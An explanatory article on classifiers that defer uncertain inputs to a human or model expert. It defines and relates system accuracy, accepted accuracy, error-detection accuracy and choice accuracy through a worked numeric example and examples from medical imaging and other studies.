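# Three accuracies of a classifier that can defer: the whole system, the rejector, and the classifier on the inputs it keeps

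## What is a learned rejector, and how does it divide the work?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or pneumonia or no pneumonia. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, even those on which it does little better than guessing. Some systems add a rejector, a rule that decides for each input whether to use the classifier's answer or send the input to a fallback. The fallback is usually a person, but it can also be a panel or a larger, more expensive model. Researchers call it the expert, a term that refers only to its role. Experts make mistakes, and on some inputs they make more than the classifier does.

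A learned rejector is a rule, learned from data, for deciding which inputs the classifier keeps and which it defers to an expert. The data are typically past inputs recorded with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. A rejector can also be as simple as one cut-off set by hand. People judge the system by the accuracy of its final answers, of its keep-or-defer decisions, or of the classifier on the inputs it keeps. All three accuracies depend on how the rejector splits the inputs, but one can rise without the others rising.

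### One chest X-ray, start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether each chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. For each film, the classifier computes a probability for each possible answer, say 0.93 for "no effusion" and 0.07 for "effusion". The larger number is the classifier's confidence. The rejector then uses the film, the classifier's probabilities, or both to decide whether to keep the film or defer it to a radiologist. If it keeps the film, "no effusion" goes into the report and no radiologist looks at the film. If it defers, the classifier's answer is discarded and the radiologist's answer is final, whether or not it is right.

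Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the system as this kind of pipeline and use chest X-rays as one motivating case. They also allow for an expert who has information the classifier lacks. For example, the radiologist may have the patient's history while privacy rules keep it out of the model. The rejector must then predict when that extra information matters without having access to it.

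The classifier answers accepted inputs, and deferred inputs go to the expert. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the rejector accepts. If the hospital takes in 1,000 films and the classifier answers 700 of them, coverage is 70%. Coverage doesn't measure how well the rejector chooses which inputs to defer. A rejector that accepted each film at random with a probability of 70% would also have a coverage of about 70%, but it would send the radiologist easy and hard films alike.

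The rejector can be placed before the classifier as a filter, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. This saves computation, because the classifier never processes the films that the filter rejects, but the filter has no access to the classifier's output and so often misses the classifier's mistakes. The rejector can also come after the classifier and use its output. Or the two can form one model, in which "defer" is an extra output beside the diagnoses, as in Mozannar and Sontag's design.

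The position matters because a rejector can turn a film away for different reasons. The film may be ambiguous, meaning that it falls in a region where healthy and diseased cases overlap or where the classifier is too simple to separate them. More training data of the same kind may not help with such films. Or the film may be novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) mentions a medical rejector that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training set. A filter can detect novelty by comparing the film with the training data, but a rejector generally needs information from the classifier to detect ambiguity.

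### With and without an expert

In selective prediction, a rejected input gets no answer, and the evaluation ignores whatever happens to it later. It measures only coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and accepted accuracy, the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets right. Either number is easy to improve alone. A rejector that accepts only the ten clearest films in a thousand may well reach perfect accepted accuracy, and one that accepts everything has full coverage. Designers therefore, as Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, either cap the error rate on accepted inputs and look for the largest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest error rate. The usual way to do the second is to rank a held-out set of films by confidence and, for a coverage of 70%, put the cut-off at the 30th percentile.

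Learning to defer also scores the expert's answers. Every film gets an answer, so the whole system has its own accuracy, which combines the classifier's results on accepted films with the radiologist's on deferred ones. Suppose the rejector holds back a film that the classifier would have misread. In selective prediction, this avoids an error. In learning to defer, it helps only if the radiologist reads the film correctly. If she also makes a mistake, the system is still wrong and has used her time. Designers can penalize the system for using her time, or limit the share of films that go to her.

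In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue for the second setting because, in practice, someone usually has to decide every case eventually, and that person will not be equally good at all of them.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to reject comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machine recognition of printed characters in the 1950s and published his analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The rule compares the expected penalty for answering with the penalty for rejecting. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and a rejection has a fixed penalty in between. Suppose the rejection penalty is 0.10. If the classifier has a 93% chance of being right on a film, answering has an expected penalty of 0.07, so the classifier keeps the film. If the chance is 85%, the expected penalty is 0.15, so rejecting is better. In general,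 the rule is to reject when the probability of being right is below one minus the rejection penalty.

If the rejection cost is zero, the rule rejects every film whose answer is at all uncertain. If there are two possible answers and the rejection cost is one half or more, it rejects nothing, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate Chow's rule for two classes and derive a limit on how much it can reject. Each rejected input has a chance of error greater than one minus the threshold, and together the rejected inputs cannot account for more than the classifier's error rate without rejection. So a classifier that errs on 4% of films, with a threshold of 0.9, can reject at most 40% of them. A good classifier cannot reject most of its inputs under this rule unless the threshold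 is very high.

All of this assumes the probabilities are the true ones, as Hellman and Raviv say at the outset. A trained classifier only estimates them, and its estimates may be badly off.

The rule carries over to an expert in one special case, when the expert's loss is the same on every input. If the radiologist is right on 95% of films of every kind, the expected error from handing one over is 0.05, so the threshold should be 0.95. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer and learning to reject are the same problem in this case, provided the penalties for passing are set to match.

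### A threshold or a separate rule

In practice, Chow's rule applies a single threshold to the classifier's confidence. A separately learned rejector has its own parameters and can use other features of the input, so it can defer a film even when the classifier is confident, or keep one when the classifier is unsure. This flexibility is useful because the expert's strengths vary from input to input, and the films that are hardest for the classifier are not always the ones where a radiologist helps. Confidence may also be unreliable, since a classifier can report 0.93 when its chance of being right is much lower.

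Madras and colleagues illustrate the first reason with skin cancer. A model does badly on melanomas that lack pigment and has low confidence on them, so a confidence threshold sends them to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at diagnosing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence, and the doctor should spend her time on illnesses she knows well.

Suppose the classifier has a 70% chance of being right on film A and the radiologist has a 60% chance. On film B, the classifier has an 85% chance and the radiologist has a 97% chance. The radiologist has time to read only one of them. A confidence threshold would hand over film A first, because the classifier is less confident about it, and this would lower the chance of a correct answer on that film by ten percentage points. Handing over film B instead would raise the chance of a correct answer on film B by twelve points.

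*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition under which a confidence threshold works as well as the best deferral rule. The paper studies cascades, in which a small model answers first and a larger one serves as the expert. The best rule defers when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for calling the second model. A confidence threshold does equally well if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the second model's. This holds when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input, but may not when it is good on only some classes.

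Jitkrittum and colleagues describe two further ways for a threshold to fail. Where the recorded labels are partly random, both models are at chance, yet the first model's low confidence triggers a call to the second that doesn't improve accuracy. And when the inputs in use differ from those in training, the confidence estimates can be wrong. But they also report that plain thresholds often work remarkably well, on a par with more elaborate training, so a learned rejector is justified only if it does better than a threshold.

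### From Chow to current systems

Much of the work that followed Chow also based the decision to reject on the classifier's own score. In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri separated the decision from the score. Their learner picks one function to classify and another to reject, each from its own family of candidates.

They motivate the split with a small example. Inputs are points on a line, and the best available classifier labels each point by which side of a boundary it falls on. Its confidence is the distance from that boundary, so a confidence threshold can only reject a band centred on the boundary. But the inputs worth rejecting are all those to the left of some other point. No band matches that region, whereas a separate rejection function can describe it with a single cutoff point. The problem arises because the classifier comes from a limited family. If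 the true probabilities were known, Chow's threshold would be enough.

Their analysis still gave rejection a fixed penalty, meant to represent the cost of further medical tests or of passing a caller to a human agent. The learner did not take into account the errors that person might make. Madras and colleagues included those errors in work that first appeared in 2017 and was published in 2018, and they named the approach "learning to defer". Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent across groups, because data on real decisions were hard to get. Mozannar and Sontag then gave a training method with theoretical guarantees for problems with any number of classes.

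Few studies in this area use real experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, believe theirs is the first test on medical images with annotations from actual readers. They used 324 chest X-rays and asked about 14 possible findings on each. No fixed group of radiologists had read all the X-rays, so the researchers pooled the readings into one composite radiologist. The AI model alone was right 92.0% of the time and the composite radiologist 91.9%. A rejector choosing between the two was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the model alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset.

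They then added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestions. Accuracy rose to as much as 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a human reader. That figure comes from the best of many designs, tested on a small set of films with a composite reader rather than an actual person. A rejector that received only the name of the finding, and never the image, matched the top score, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which reader is better at which finding.

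The expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their rejector therefore uses both the image and the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, and shifts cases to the classifier as the expert tires. Because it gets new results only for the inputs it defers, it carries the last known result forward between deferrals. The experts in their tests are simulated, some from the accuracy curves of real annotators.

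Hospitals have been more cautious, although the appeal of handing over part of the reading is clear. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* estimates that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show any abnormality, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal films. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a pilot that began in January 2025 at a polyclinic in Singapore, which takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month. An AI tool sorts the films, and those it marks abnormal get a radiologist's report the same day. The attending doctor can review and act on a "normal" film at once, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. Doctors can override the sorting in either direction.

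Every film in the Singapore pilot still gets a formal report, so the tool changes the order of the work but the classifier never makes the final decision, and strictly speaking its coverage is zero. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider the next step for the United Kingdom, which is whether normal films could be reported without a human reader.

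## How are the three accuracies defined, and how are they linked?

All three accuracies are calculated from the same set of counts. Before letting a classifier report films on its own, a hospital can take past films with known diagnoses and record, for each film, whether the classifier was right, whether the radiologist was right, and which of the two answers the rejector chose. Each accuracy is one sum of these counts divided by another, and the definitions differ only in which inputs go into each sum.

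### An example with 1,000 inputs

This example uses 1,000 inputs in three groups. Group 1 has 600 inputs, and the classifier is right on 95% of them and the expert on 90%. Group 2 has 200 inputs that are hard for both, and the classifier is right on 70% and the expert on 60%. Group 3 has the other 200, and the classifier is right on 55% and the expert on 90%. Within each group, the classifier and the expert make errors independently, so both are right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of group 1, or 513 inputs. The other counts follow in the same way.

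| | Inputs | Both right | Only classifier right | Only expert right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 600 | 513 | 57 | 27 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 200 | 84 | 56 | 36 | 24 |
| Group 3 | 200 | 99 | 11 | 81 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 696 | 124 | 144 | 36 |

The classifier would be right on 820 inputs if it answered all of them, so its full-coverage accuracy, A0, is 82%. The expert alone would be right on 840, or 84%. A rejector, policy X, accepts every input in group 1 and defers groups 2 and 3, so its coverage, c, is 60%.

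### System accuracy and accepted accuracy

System accuracy, S, is the share of all inputs whose final answer is right, whether it came from the classifier or the expert. Under policy X, the classifier gets 570 inputs right in group 1, and the expert gets 120 right in group 2 and 180 in group 3. The total is 870, so S is 87%, which is higher than the classifier or the expert could achieve alone.

Papers often express the accuracy of the whole system as an error rate. Mozannar and Sontag define the system's loss as the classifier's errors on accepted inputs plus the expert's errors on deferred ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) treats the whole system as one classifier that returns the classifier's answer when the rejector outputs 0 and the expert's when it outputs 1. The definition also works for the experts in Mou and colleagues' work, who tire, so their chance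 of being right depends on the time as well as the input.

Accepted accuracy, A, is the fraction of accepted inputs that the classifier gets right. For policy X it is 570 out of 600, or 95%. It is also called selective accuracy, nonrejected accuracy or reliable accuracy. It is undefined when the rejector accepts nothing.

### What counts as a right decision to defer

Rejector accuracy is the share of keep-or-defer decisions that are right. Definitions of "right" differ between papers, so the same rejector can get very different scores on the same inputs.

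One way to score the rejector is by how well it spots the classifier's mistakes. Error-detection accuracy, Q, is the share of decisions in which the rejector keeps a correct answer or defers a wrong one. Policy X keeps 570 correct answers and defers 150 wrong ones (60 in group 2 and 90 in group 3), so Q is 72%. Q does not depend on the expert's answers. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), on language models that can decline to answer, uses this measure under the name "abstain accuracy". *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) extends it to answers that are partly right, such as a model's transcription of text in an image. A transcription with a correctness of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the total if the system keeps it and 0.2 if the system withholds it.

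Another way to score the rejector is by how often it picks the better of the two answers. This choice accuracy, R, covers only the inputs on which exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right, because on the others the choice doesn't affect whether the final answer is right. In the example, exactly one is right on 268 inputs. Policy X chooses correctly on 57 of them in group 1, 36 in group 2 and 81 in group 3, so R is 174/268, or 64.9%.

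*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people use AI advice, uses a measure similar to R. It measures the accuracy of people's final decisions on cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one party is right in each of these cases. With more than two, both can be wrong, and such cases lower the score even though neither answer was correct. The study also separates how often people follow the AI when only the AI is right from how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. The same split for policy X shows that it defers 117 of the 144 inputs that only the expert gets right (81%) but keeps just 57 of the 124 that only the classifier gets right (46%), so most of its bad choices are unnecessary deferrals.

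In the remaining version, someone labels each input in advance as one the system should or should not answer, and a decision is right if it matches the label. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines its measures this way, with human labels for the questions on which a model should abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, abstaining is right when none of the listed options is correct.

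The benchmark's rule can contradict Q. Suppose one of the options is correct, but the model would have picked a wrong one and abstains instead. Under Q the abstention is right because it prevented an error, but under the benchmark's rule it is a false abstention. The benchmark's overall score is called "abstention accuracy", almost the same name that *Answering the Wrong Question* gives to Q, but the two scores measure different things.

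Someone also has to decide how to label borderline inputs. *VisAlign* (2023), which tests image classifiers on ten classes of mammals, has images on which the model must act, images on which it must abstain, and uncertain images. By default, it moves an uncertain image into the "must act" group if the probability of the original label exceeds 0.5.

The mix of labels matters too. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested language models on 608 questions that the supplied documents could answer and 128 that they could not. A model that never refused would match the answer-or-refuse label on 83% of them. They instead report an F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. A model that never refused would score zero. Their untuned models scored at most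 0.429, and models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning about the documents scored at least 0.826.

Final answers can be good even when the match with such labels is low. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) makes this point about a router that sorts queries by difficulty and is scored against an ideal sorting. When the router puts a query in the wrong difficulty level, its score drops, but the procedure for that level may still answer the query correctly.

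### Condessa and colleagues' three measures

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) gives the most systematic treatment of the case without an expert. Its measures are meant for situations where nobody has quantified how bad errors and rejections are, though it also shows how to include this information. Two of the measures are nonrejected accuracy, A, and classification quality, Q.

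Their other measure, rejection quality, is the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio among all inputs. If nobody answered the inputs that policy X turns away, its rejected set would hold 150 wrong answers and 250 right ones, a ratio of 0.60. Over all 1,000 inputs the ratio is 180 to 820, or about 0.22, so the rejection quality is 2.73. Any value above 1 means that errors are more concentrated among the rejected inputs than in the whole set, and that A is therefore higher than A0.

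The measures reach their best values under different conditions. Q is 1 only if the rejector removes every wrong answer and no right one. A is 1 whenever no wrong answers remain among the accepted inputs, even if the rejector threw out hundreds of right ones. Rejection quality is infinite when every rejected input is an error, so a rejector that catches a single mistake and misses the other 179 gets the top score. Hendrickx and colleagues object to this measure because it favours rejectors that turn away very little.

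Condessa and colleagues then treat the rejector as a classifier that sorts the original classifier's answers into right ones, which it should keep, and wrong ones, which it should reject. This makes their three measures equivalent to standard ones. Q is the rejector's accuracy. A is its precision, the share of the answers it keeps that are right. Rejection quality is its positive likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a test flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones.

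"Positive" must mean an answer the rejector keeps when we compute precision, but an answer it rejects when we compute the likelihood ratio. Policy X rejects 150 of the 180 wrong answers (83.3%) and 250 of the 820 right ones (30.5%), so the likelihood ratio is 83.3 divided by 30.5, or 2.73, as before.

A confusion matrix is a table of the four possible results of a two-way sorting: right answers kept, wrong answers kept, right answers rejected and wrong answers rejected. Condessa and colleagues prove that A, Q and the rejected fraction r (which is 1 − c) determine the whole table. As shares of all inputs, the entries are:

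- right and kept: A(1 − r)
- wrong and kept: (1 − A)(1 − r)
- wrong and rejected: Q − A(1 − r)
- right and rejected: r − Q + A(1 − r)

For policy X these come to 57%, 3%, 15% and 25%. (The coefficients printed in the paper's proof give different results for the two rejected entries, apparently through a slip, but the expressions above follow directly from the paper's definitions.)

The theorem lets readers work out figures that published results don't show directly. Condessa and colleagues give the example of a classifier that rejects 20% of its inputs, with an A of 62.5% and a Q of 65%. Out of every 100 inputs, it must keep 50 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and reject 15 wrong and 5 right. Without the rejector, it would have been right on 55.

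But the table doesn't include an expert, so A, Q and r don't determine the system accuracy S. If an infallible expert handled the inputs that policy X defers, S would rise from 87% to 97%, while A, Q and r would stay the same.

### How the deferred inputs determine the gain

Accounting for the expert requires two more accuracies, both measured only on the deferred inputs. E is the expert's accuracy, and D is the accuracy the classifier would have had. Under policy X, the expert is right on 300 of the 400 deferred inputs, so E is 75%. The classifier would have been right on 250 of them, so D is 62.5%.

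System accuracy is the average of A and E, weighted by how many inputs each side answers:

S = cA + (1 − c)E

For policy X, the system accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87. The same formula holds for published figures. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the classifier kept 51.67% of inputs and was right on 99.2% of them, the expert was right on 93.18% of the rest, and the system accuracy was 96.29%.

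If the classifier had answered everything, D would take the place of E:

A0 = cA + (1 − c)D

This gives 0.57 + 0.25 = 0.82, as it should. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves the gain from deferring:

S − A0 = (1 − c)(E − D)

For policy X the gain is 0.4 × 0.125, or 5 percentage points. The gain doesn't depend on A, only on the share of inputs the rejector defers and how much more accurate the expert is than the classifier on them. If the classifier would have been more accurate on those inputs, deferring them lowers system accuracy, even if the expert is more accurate overall.

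Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove this as a break-even rule, under which sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. Their model uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. For one set of deferred days, the break-even reviewer accuracy under the rule was 93.05%. When they varied the reviewer's accuracy, deferral began to raise accuracy somewhere between 90% and 95%.

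Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a matching result for cascades, in which a second model serves as the expert. Two deferral rules give the same system accuracy exactly when the second model has the same total expected advantage over the first on the inputs each rule defers. A rule that defers a few inputs with a large advantage can therefore have the same system accuracy as one that defers many with a small advantage, though their accepted accuracies may differ widely.

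The equation for A0 also gives D when a paper doesn't report it. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, classified doctors' notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. On a test set of 5,000 notes, the classifier's accuracy was 71.5% when it answered everything. Their rules accepted 72.3% of the notes, and its accuracy on those was 84.4%, so it would have been right on only about 38% of the deferred notes. The whole system would improve on the classifier alone if clinicians were right on more than 38% of the deferred notes, which seems easy to achieve. Ali and colleagues leave tests with clinicians to future work, so the system accuracy is unknown.

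### When error detection beats accepting everything

Q has the same structure as S, except that a deferred input now counts as a success when the classifier would have been wrong:

Q = cA + (1 − c)(1 − D)

A rejector that accepts everything makes a right decision, in this sense, whenever the classifier is right. Its Q is simply A0. Subtracting A0 gives:

Q − A0 = (1 − c)(1 − 2D)

The result is positive only if D is below one half, meaning the classifier is wrong on more than half of the inputs the rejector defers. For policy X, D is 62.5%, so the result is negative. Its Q is 72%, which is 10 points below the A0 of 82%.

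An accurate classifier makes the condition hard to meet. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a model that deferred 1% of its images to people was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The rejector had clearly found images on which the model was weak, but the model was still right on more than half of them, so deferring them lowered Q slightly. Ali and colleagues' rules do meet the condition. With D at about 38%, their Q works out at about 78%, well above 71.5%.

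In *Robust Hyperspectral Image Classification with Rejection Fields* (2015), Condessa and his co-authors suggest reading Q as the accuracy of a classifier without rejection that makes the same number of correct decisions as the whole system. They classified the pixels of an aerial image of farmland by crop. Their classifier was right on 73.5% of pixels without rejection, and on 80.9% of the accepted pixels when 14.7% were rejected. Q was then 79.2%. For oats, the classifier got all 20 pixels wrong and the rejector removed all 20, so Q was 100%, but the table gives an accepted accuracy of 0% even though no oats pixels were accepted.

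Policy X raises the accuracy of the final answers by 5 points, but this reading suggests that its rejector does harm, since the system is "equivalent" to a classifier with an accuracy of 72%. Q counts all 250 of the right answers that the policy defers as mistakes, although the expert also gets 183 of those inputs right. It counts all 150 of the deferred wrong answers as successes, although the expert gets 33 of those inputs wrong too. Q is a more sensible guide when there is no expert to answer rejected inputs, because every right answer that is deferred is then lost.

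### System accuracy and choice accuracy

R avoids this mismatch because it counts only the decisions that affect the final answer. Let b be the share of all inputs that both classifier and expert get right, and d the share that exactly one gets right. An input in b ends with a right answer whatever the rejector does. An input that both get wrong ends with a wrong one. On the inputs in d, the final answer is right exactly when the rejector picks the right party. So:

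S = b + dR

For the example, 0.696 + 0.268 × 0.649 = 0.87.

Kim and Chelikavada (2026), in *Zoom Consistency*, use the same breakdown for two models that predict where to click on a screenshot. On 1,581 test cases, both models were right 883 times, only the specialist 383 times, only the generalist 79 times, and neither 236 times. A router chose between their answers. Compared with always using the specialist, it corrected 48 errors and introduced 35. R is therefore 396/462, or 85.7%, and system accuracy is 80.9%.

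R has to be compared with the R from always choosing the better party, not with 50%. The router's R is 85.7%, but always choosing the specialist already gives an R of 82.9% and a system accuracy of 80.1%, and the difference between the router and the specialist was not statistically significant.

The same formula gives the highest possible system accuracy. A perfect rejector has an R of 1, so its system accuracy is b + d, or 96.4% in the example. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) shows that, for any pool of models, perfect selection beats the best model alone by the share of inputs that the best model gets wrong and another gets right. In the example, the expert is more accurate than the classifier, and it gets 12.4% of inputs wrong that the classifier gets right, so a perfect rejector beats the expert alone by 12.4 percentage points.

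An actual rejector falls short of the ceiling by d(1 − R), which is 9.4 points for policy X. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, prove a version of this for models that answer each problem many times, where a model "covers" a problem if its chance of success reaches a set threshold. They also use it to set a minimum standard for the router. In the three-group example, a rejector needs an R above 144/268, or 53.7%, to beat the expert alone, and policy X meets this requirement. For five versions of a vision-language model on geometry problems, Cakiroglu and colleagues put the requirement at 51.8% of the problems on which the versions differed.

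They also warn that luck can distort measurements of d. With only 16 answers per model and problem, some models look better than others on a problem by chance. A perfect chooser appeared to beat the best single version by 11.3 points, but the gap was still 9.6 points on average after they shuffled the recorded answers among the versions to remove any real differences. None of the routers they tested on those five versions produced a detectable gain.

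### Which accuracies rank rejectors the same way

The shares b and d depend on the classifier and the expert, not the rejector. If the classifier, expert and test inputs stay the same and d is above zero, S is a constant plus a positive multiple of R, so ranking rejectors by S or by R gives the same order. In the example, raising R by one percentage point raises S by 0.268 percentage points.

Q and A can give a different order, as a comparison of policy X with the two trivial policies shows.

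| | c | S | R | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 82% | 46.3% | 82% | 82% |
| Defer everything | 0% | 84% | 53.7% | 18% | undefined |
| Policy X | 60% | 87% | 64.9% | 72% | 95% |

Policy X is best on S and R, and accepting everything is worst. Accepting everything is best on Q. Policy X is better than accepting everything on both A and S, but this match is a coincidence, because a policy Y that also accepted group 2 would raise S to 89% and lower A to 88.75%.

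The match between S and R holds only for a fixed pair of classifier and expert. Suppose that, within each group, the two erred on the same inputs as often as their error rates allowed, instead of erring independently. Policy X would still have a system accuracy of 87%, because each party's accuracy in each group is unchanged. But there would be only 120 inputs on which exactly one of them was right, and policy X would choose correctly on 100 of those, so R would rise from 64.9% to 83.3% with no change in the rejector. Retraining the classifier also changes b and d. When a method such as Mozannar and Sontag's trains the classifier and the rejector together, the system with the lower R may have the higher S.

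## What does each accuracy reveal about a rejector, and what does it hide?

A high accuracy can come from a good rejector, an accurate classifier, a strong expert or a test set full of easy inputs. Each accuracy also has a trivial policy that scores well on it, such as deferring everything or deferring nothing, so a published figure means little without that policy's score for comparison.

### Accepted accuracy

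Accepted accuracy, A, shows how safe it is to rely on an answer that nobody reviews. If A is 99% on films like the hospital's own, about one in a hundred reports that go out without a radiologist's check will be wrong. System accuracy can't show this, because it also counts the films the radiologist read.

A rejector that accepts only the film on which the classifier is most certain will almost always have an A of 100%, so A should always be reported with the coverage. The number of accepted films matters too, because a classifier that is right on only 74% of such films would still get ten out of ten right, for an A of 100%, about one time in twenty.

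A also depends on how accurate the classifier is before any inputs are rejected. Random rejection leaves A equal, on average, to the full-coverage accuracy A0, so if the classifier is right on 97% of all films, an A of 97% doesn't show that the rejector is better than random. Policy X, which accepts group 1 of the three-group example and defers the rest, raises A from 82% to 95%.

Even a real improvement in A holds only for inputs like those in the test set. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. It also tested the image rejectors on images of random pixels, all of which an ideal rejector would reject. The method that ranked first for error on ordinary accepted inputs averages the confidence of several networks. It accepted about 22% of the random images when its cut-off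 was set for 70% coverage, and about 70% of them when it was set for 99%. No method rejected all the random images on every dataset.

### Error-detection accuracy and the base rate

Error-detection accuracy, Q, measures how often the rejector correctly keeps the classifier's right answers and defers its mistakes. Q can be high even if the rejector finds no mistakes, because a good classifier makes few. If the classifier is right on 95% of films, a rejector that never defers has a Q of 95%.

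A useful rejector can score lower than that. Suppose the classifier classifies 2,000 films and gets 100 wrong. The rejector defers 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 95 of the 1,900 right ones, so its Q is 1,885/2,000, or 94.25%. Reporting the deferral rates for wrong and right answers separately avoids the problem. Here they are 80% and 5%. A rejector that never defers has 0% for both, one that always defers has 100% for both, and one that defers at random has about the same rate for both.

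The 95% is a base rate, the share of cases on which the default decision happens to be right. Base rates matter just as much when people label in advance which inputs a system should answer. On the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues, answering is the right decision for 608 of the 736 questions, so a model that answers everything scores 82.6%. With a 40-word prompt, an untuned version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5%. Together with its F1 score of 0.015, this implies that the model refused only three questions and was right to refuse only one. No untuned model beat 82.6% by more than the benchmark's noise margin of 3.4 percentage points. The models that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 92.7% and 97.6%.

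A base rate depends on the test set, and Mishra and colleagues don't claim that theirs matches real use. The same policy of answering everything would score only 68.8% on the 943 examples they set aside for training and validation, because 649 of those are answerable.

A model that never refused would score zero on the paper's F1 for refusals, but one that refused every question would score 0.296, because it would catch all 128 unanswerable questions and 17.4% of its refusals would be warranted. Five of the eight scores for untuned models in the paper's main comparison are lower than this.

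### System accuracy and four comparisons

System accuracy, S, measures the benefit to the user, who cares whether the final answer is right, not who gave it. Because S doesn't depend on who gave the answer, it reveals little about the rejector by itself. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of films and the radiologist on 99%. Deferring every film gives an S of 99%. Deciding whether to defer each film by coin toss gives 89.5%, 9.5 points better than the classifier alone, even though the decision has nothing to do with the film.

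Four comparisons, all with the same classifier, expert and test inputs, separate the rejector's contribution from theirs:

- **The classifier alone.** If the system doesn't beat it, deferring has not improved the answers.
- **The expert alone.** If the system doesn't beat this, the only reason to use the classifier is to save the expert's time.
- **Random deferral at the same coverage.** This takes as much of the expert's time as the real rejector does, but without choosing which inputs to send.
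- **A perfect rejector.** This gives the highest S that the pair can reach.

Nobody has to run an experiment to find the score for random deferral. If E0 is the expert's accuracy on all inputs, it is:

S(random) = cA0 + (1 − c)E0

In the three-group example, A0 is 82% and E0 is 84%, so random deferral at 60% coverage gives 0.492 + 0.336, or 82.8%.

| | S | A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 82% | 82% | 82% |
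| Expert alone | 84% | undefined | 18% |
| Random deferral, 60% coverage | 82.8% | 82% | 56.4% |
| Policy X, 60% coverage | 87% | 95% | 72% |
| Perfect rejector, 60% coverage | 96.4% | 94% to 100% | 70.8% to 78% |

Policy X is 5 points better than the classifier alone, but 0.8 of those points would have come from deferring at random to a slightly better expert. The other 4.2 come from the choice of inputs. Subtracting the formula for random deferral from the one for S shows where they arise:

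S − S(random) = c(A − A0) + (1 − c)(E − E0)

For policy X, this is 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × (−0.09). The policy gains 7.8 points by keeping inputs that suit the classifier and loses 3.6 because the inputs it defers are harder than average for the expert too. Only the gain would show up in A.

The perfect rejector must keep the 124 inputs that only the classifier gets right and defer the 144 that only the expert gets right. It can keep or defer any of the others, so the system can reach 96.4% accuracy at any coverage from 12.4% to 85.6%. At 60% coverage, the rejector's A depends on how many of the 36 inputs that both get wrong it keeps. If it keeps them all, A is 94%, which is lower than policy X's. However many it keeps, its Q stays below the 82% that comes from never deferring.

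These comparisons also help interpret published results that omit some of them. Mozannar and Sontag tested several rejectors on 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In one version, the expert was a simulated moderator who was equally reliable on all tweets. The classifier alone was right on 88.26% of tweets and the expert alone on 89.76%. When the rejector estimated each one's chance of being right and chose the one with the higher chance, the system was right on 93.22%. The paper gives no figure for random deferral, but at any coverage its accuracy must fall between the classifier's and the expert's. The rejector's choices therefore added at least 3.46 points over random deferral.

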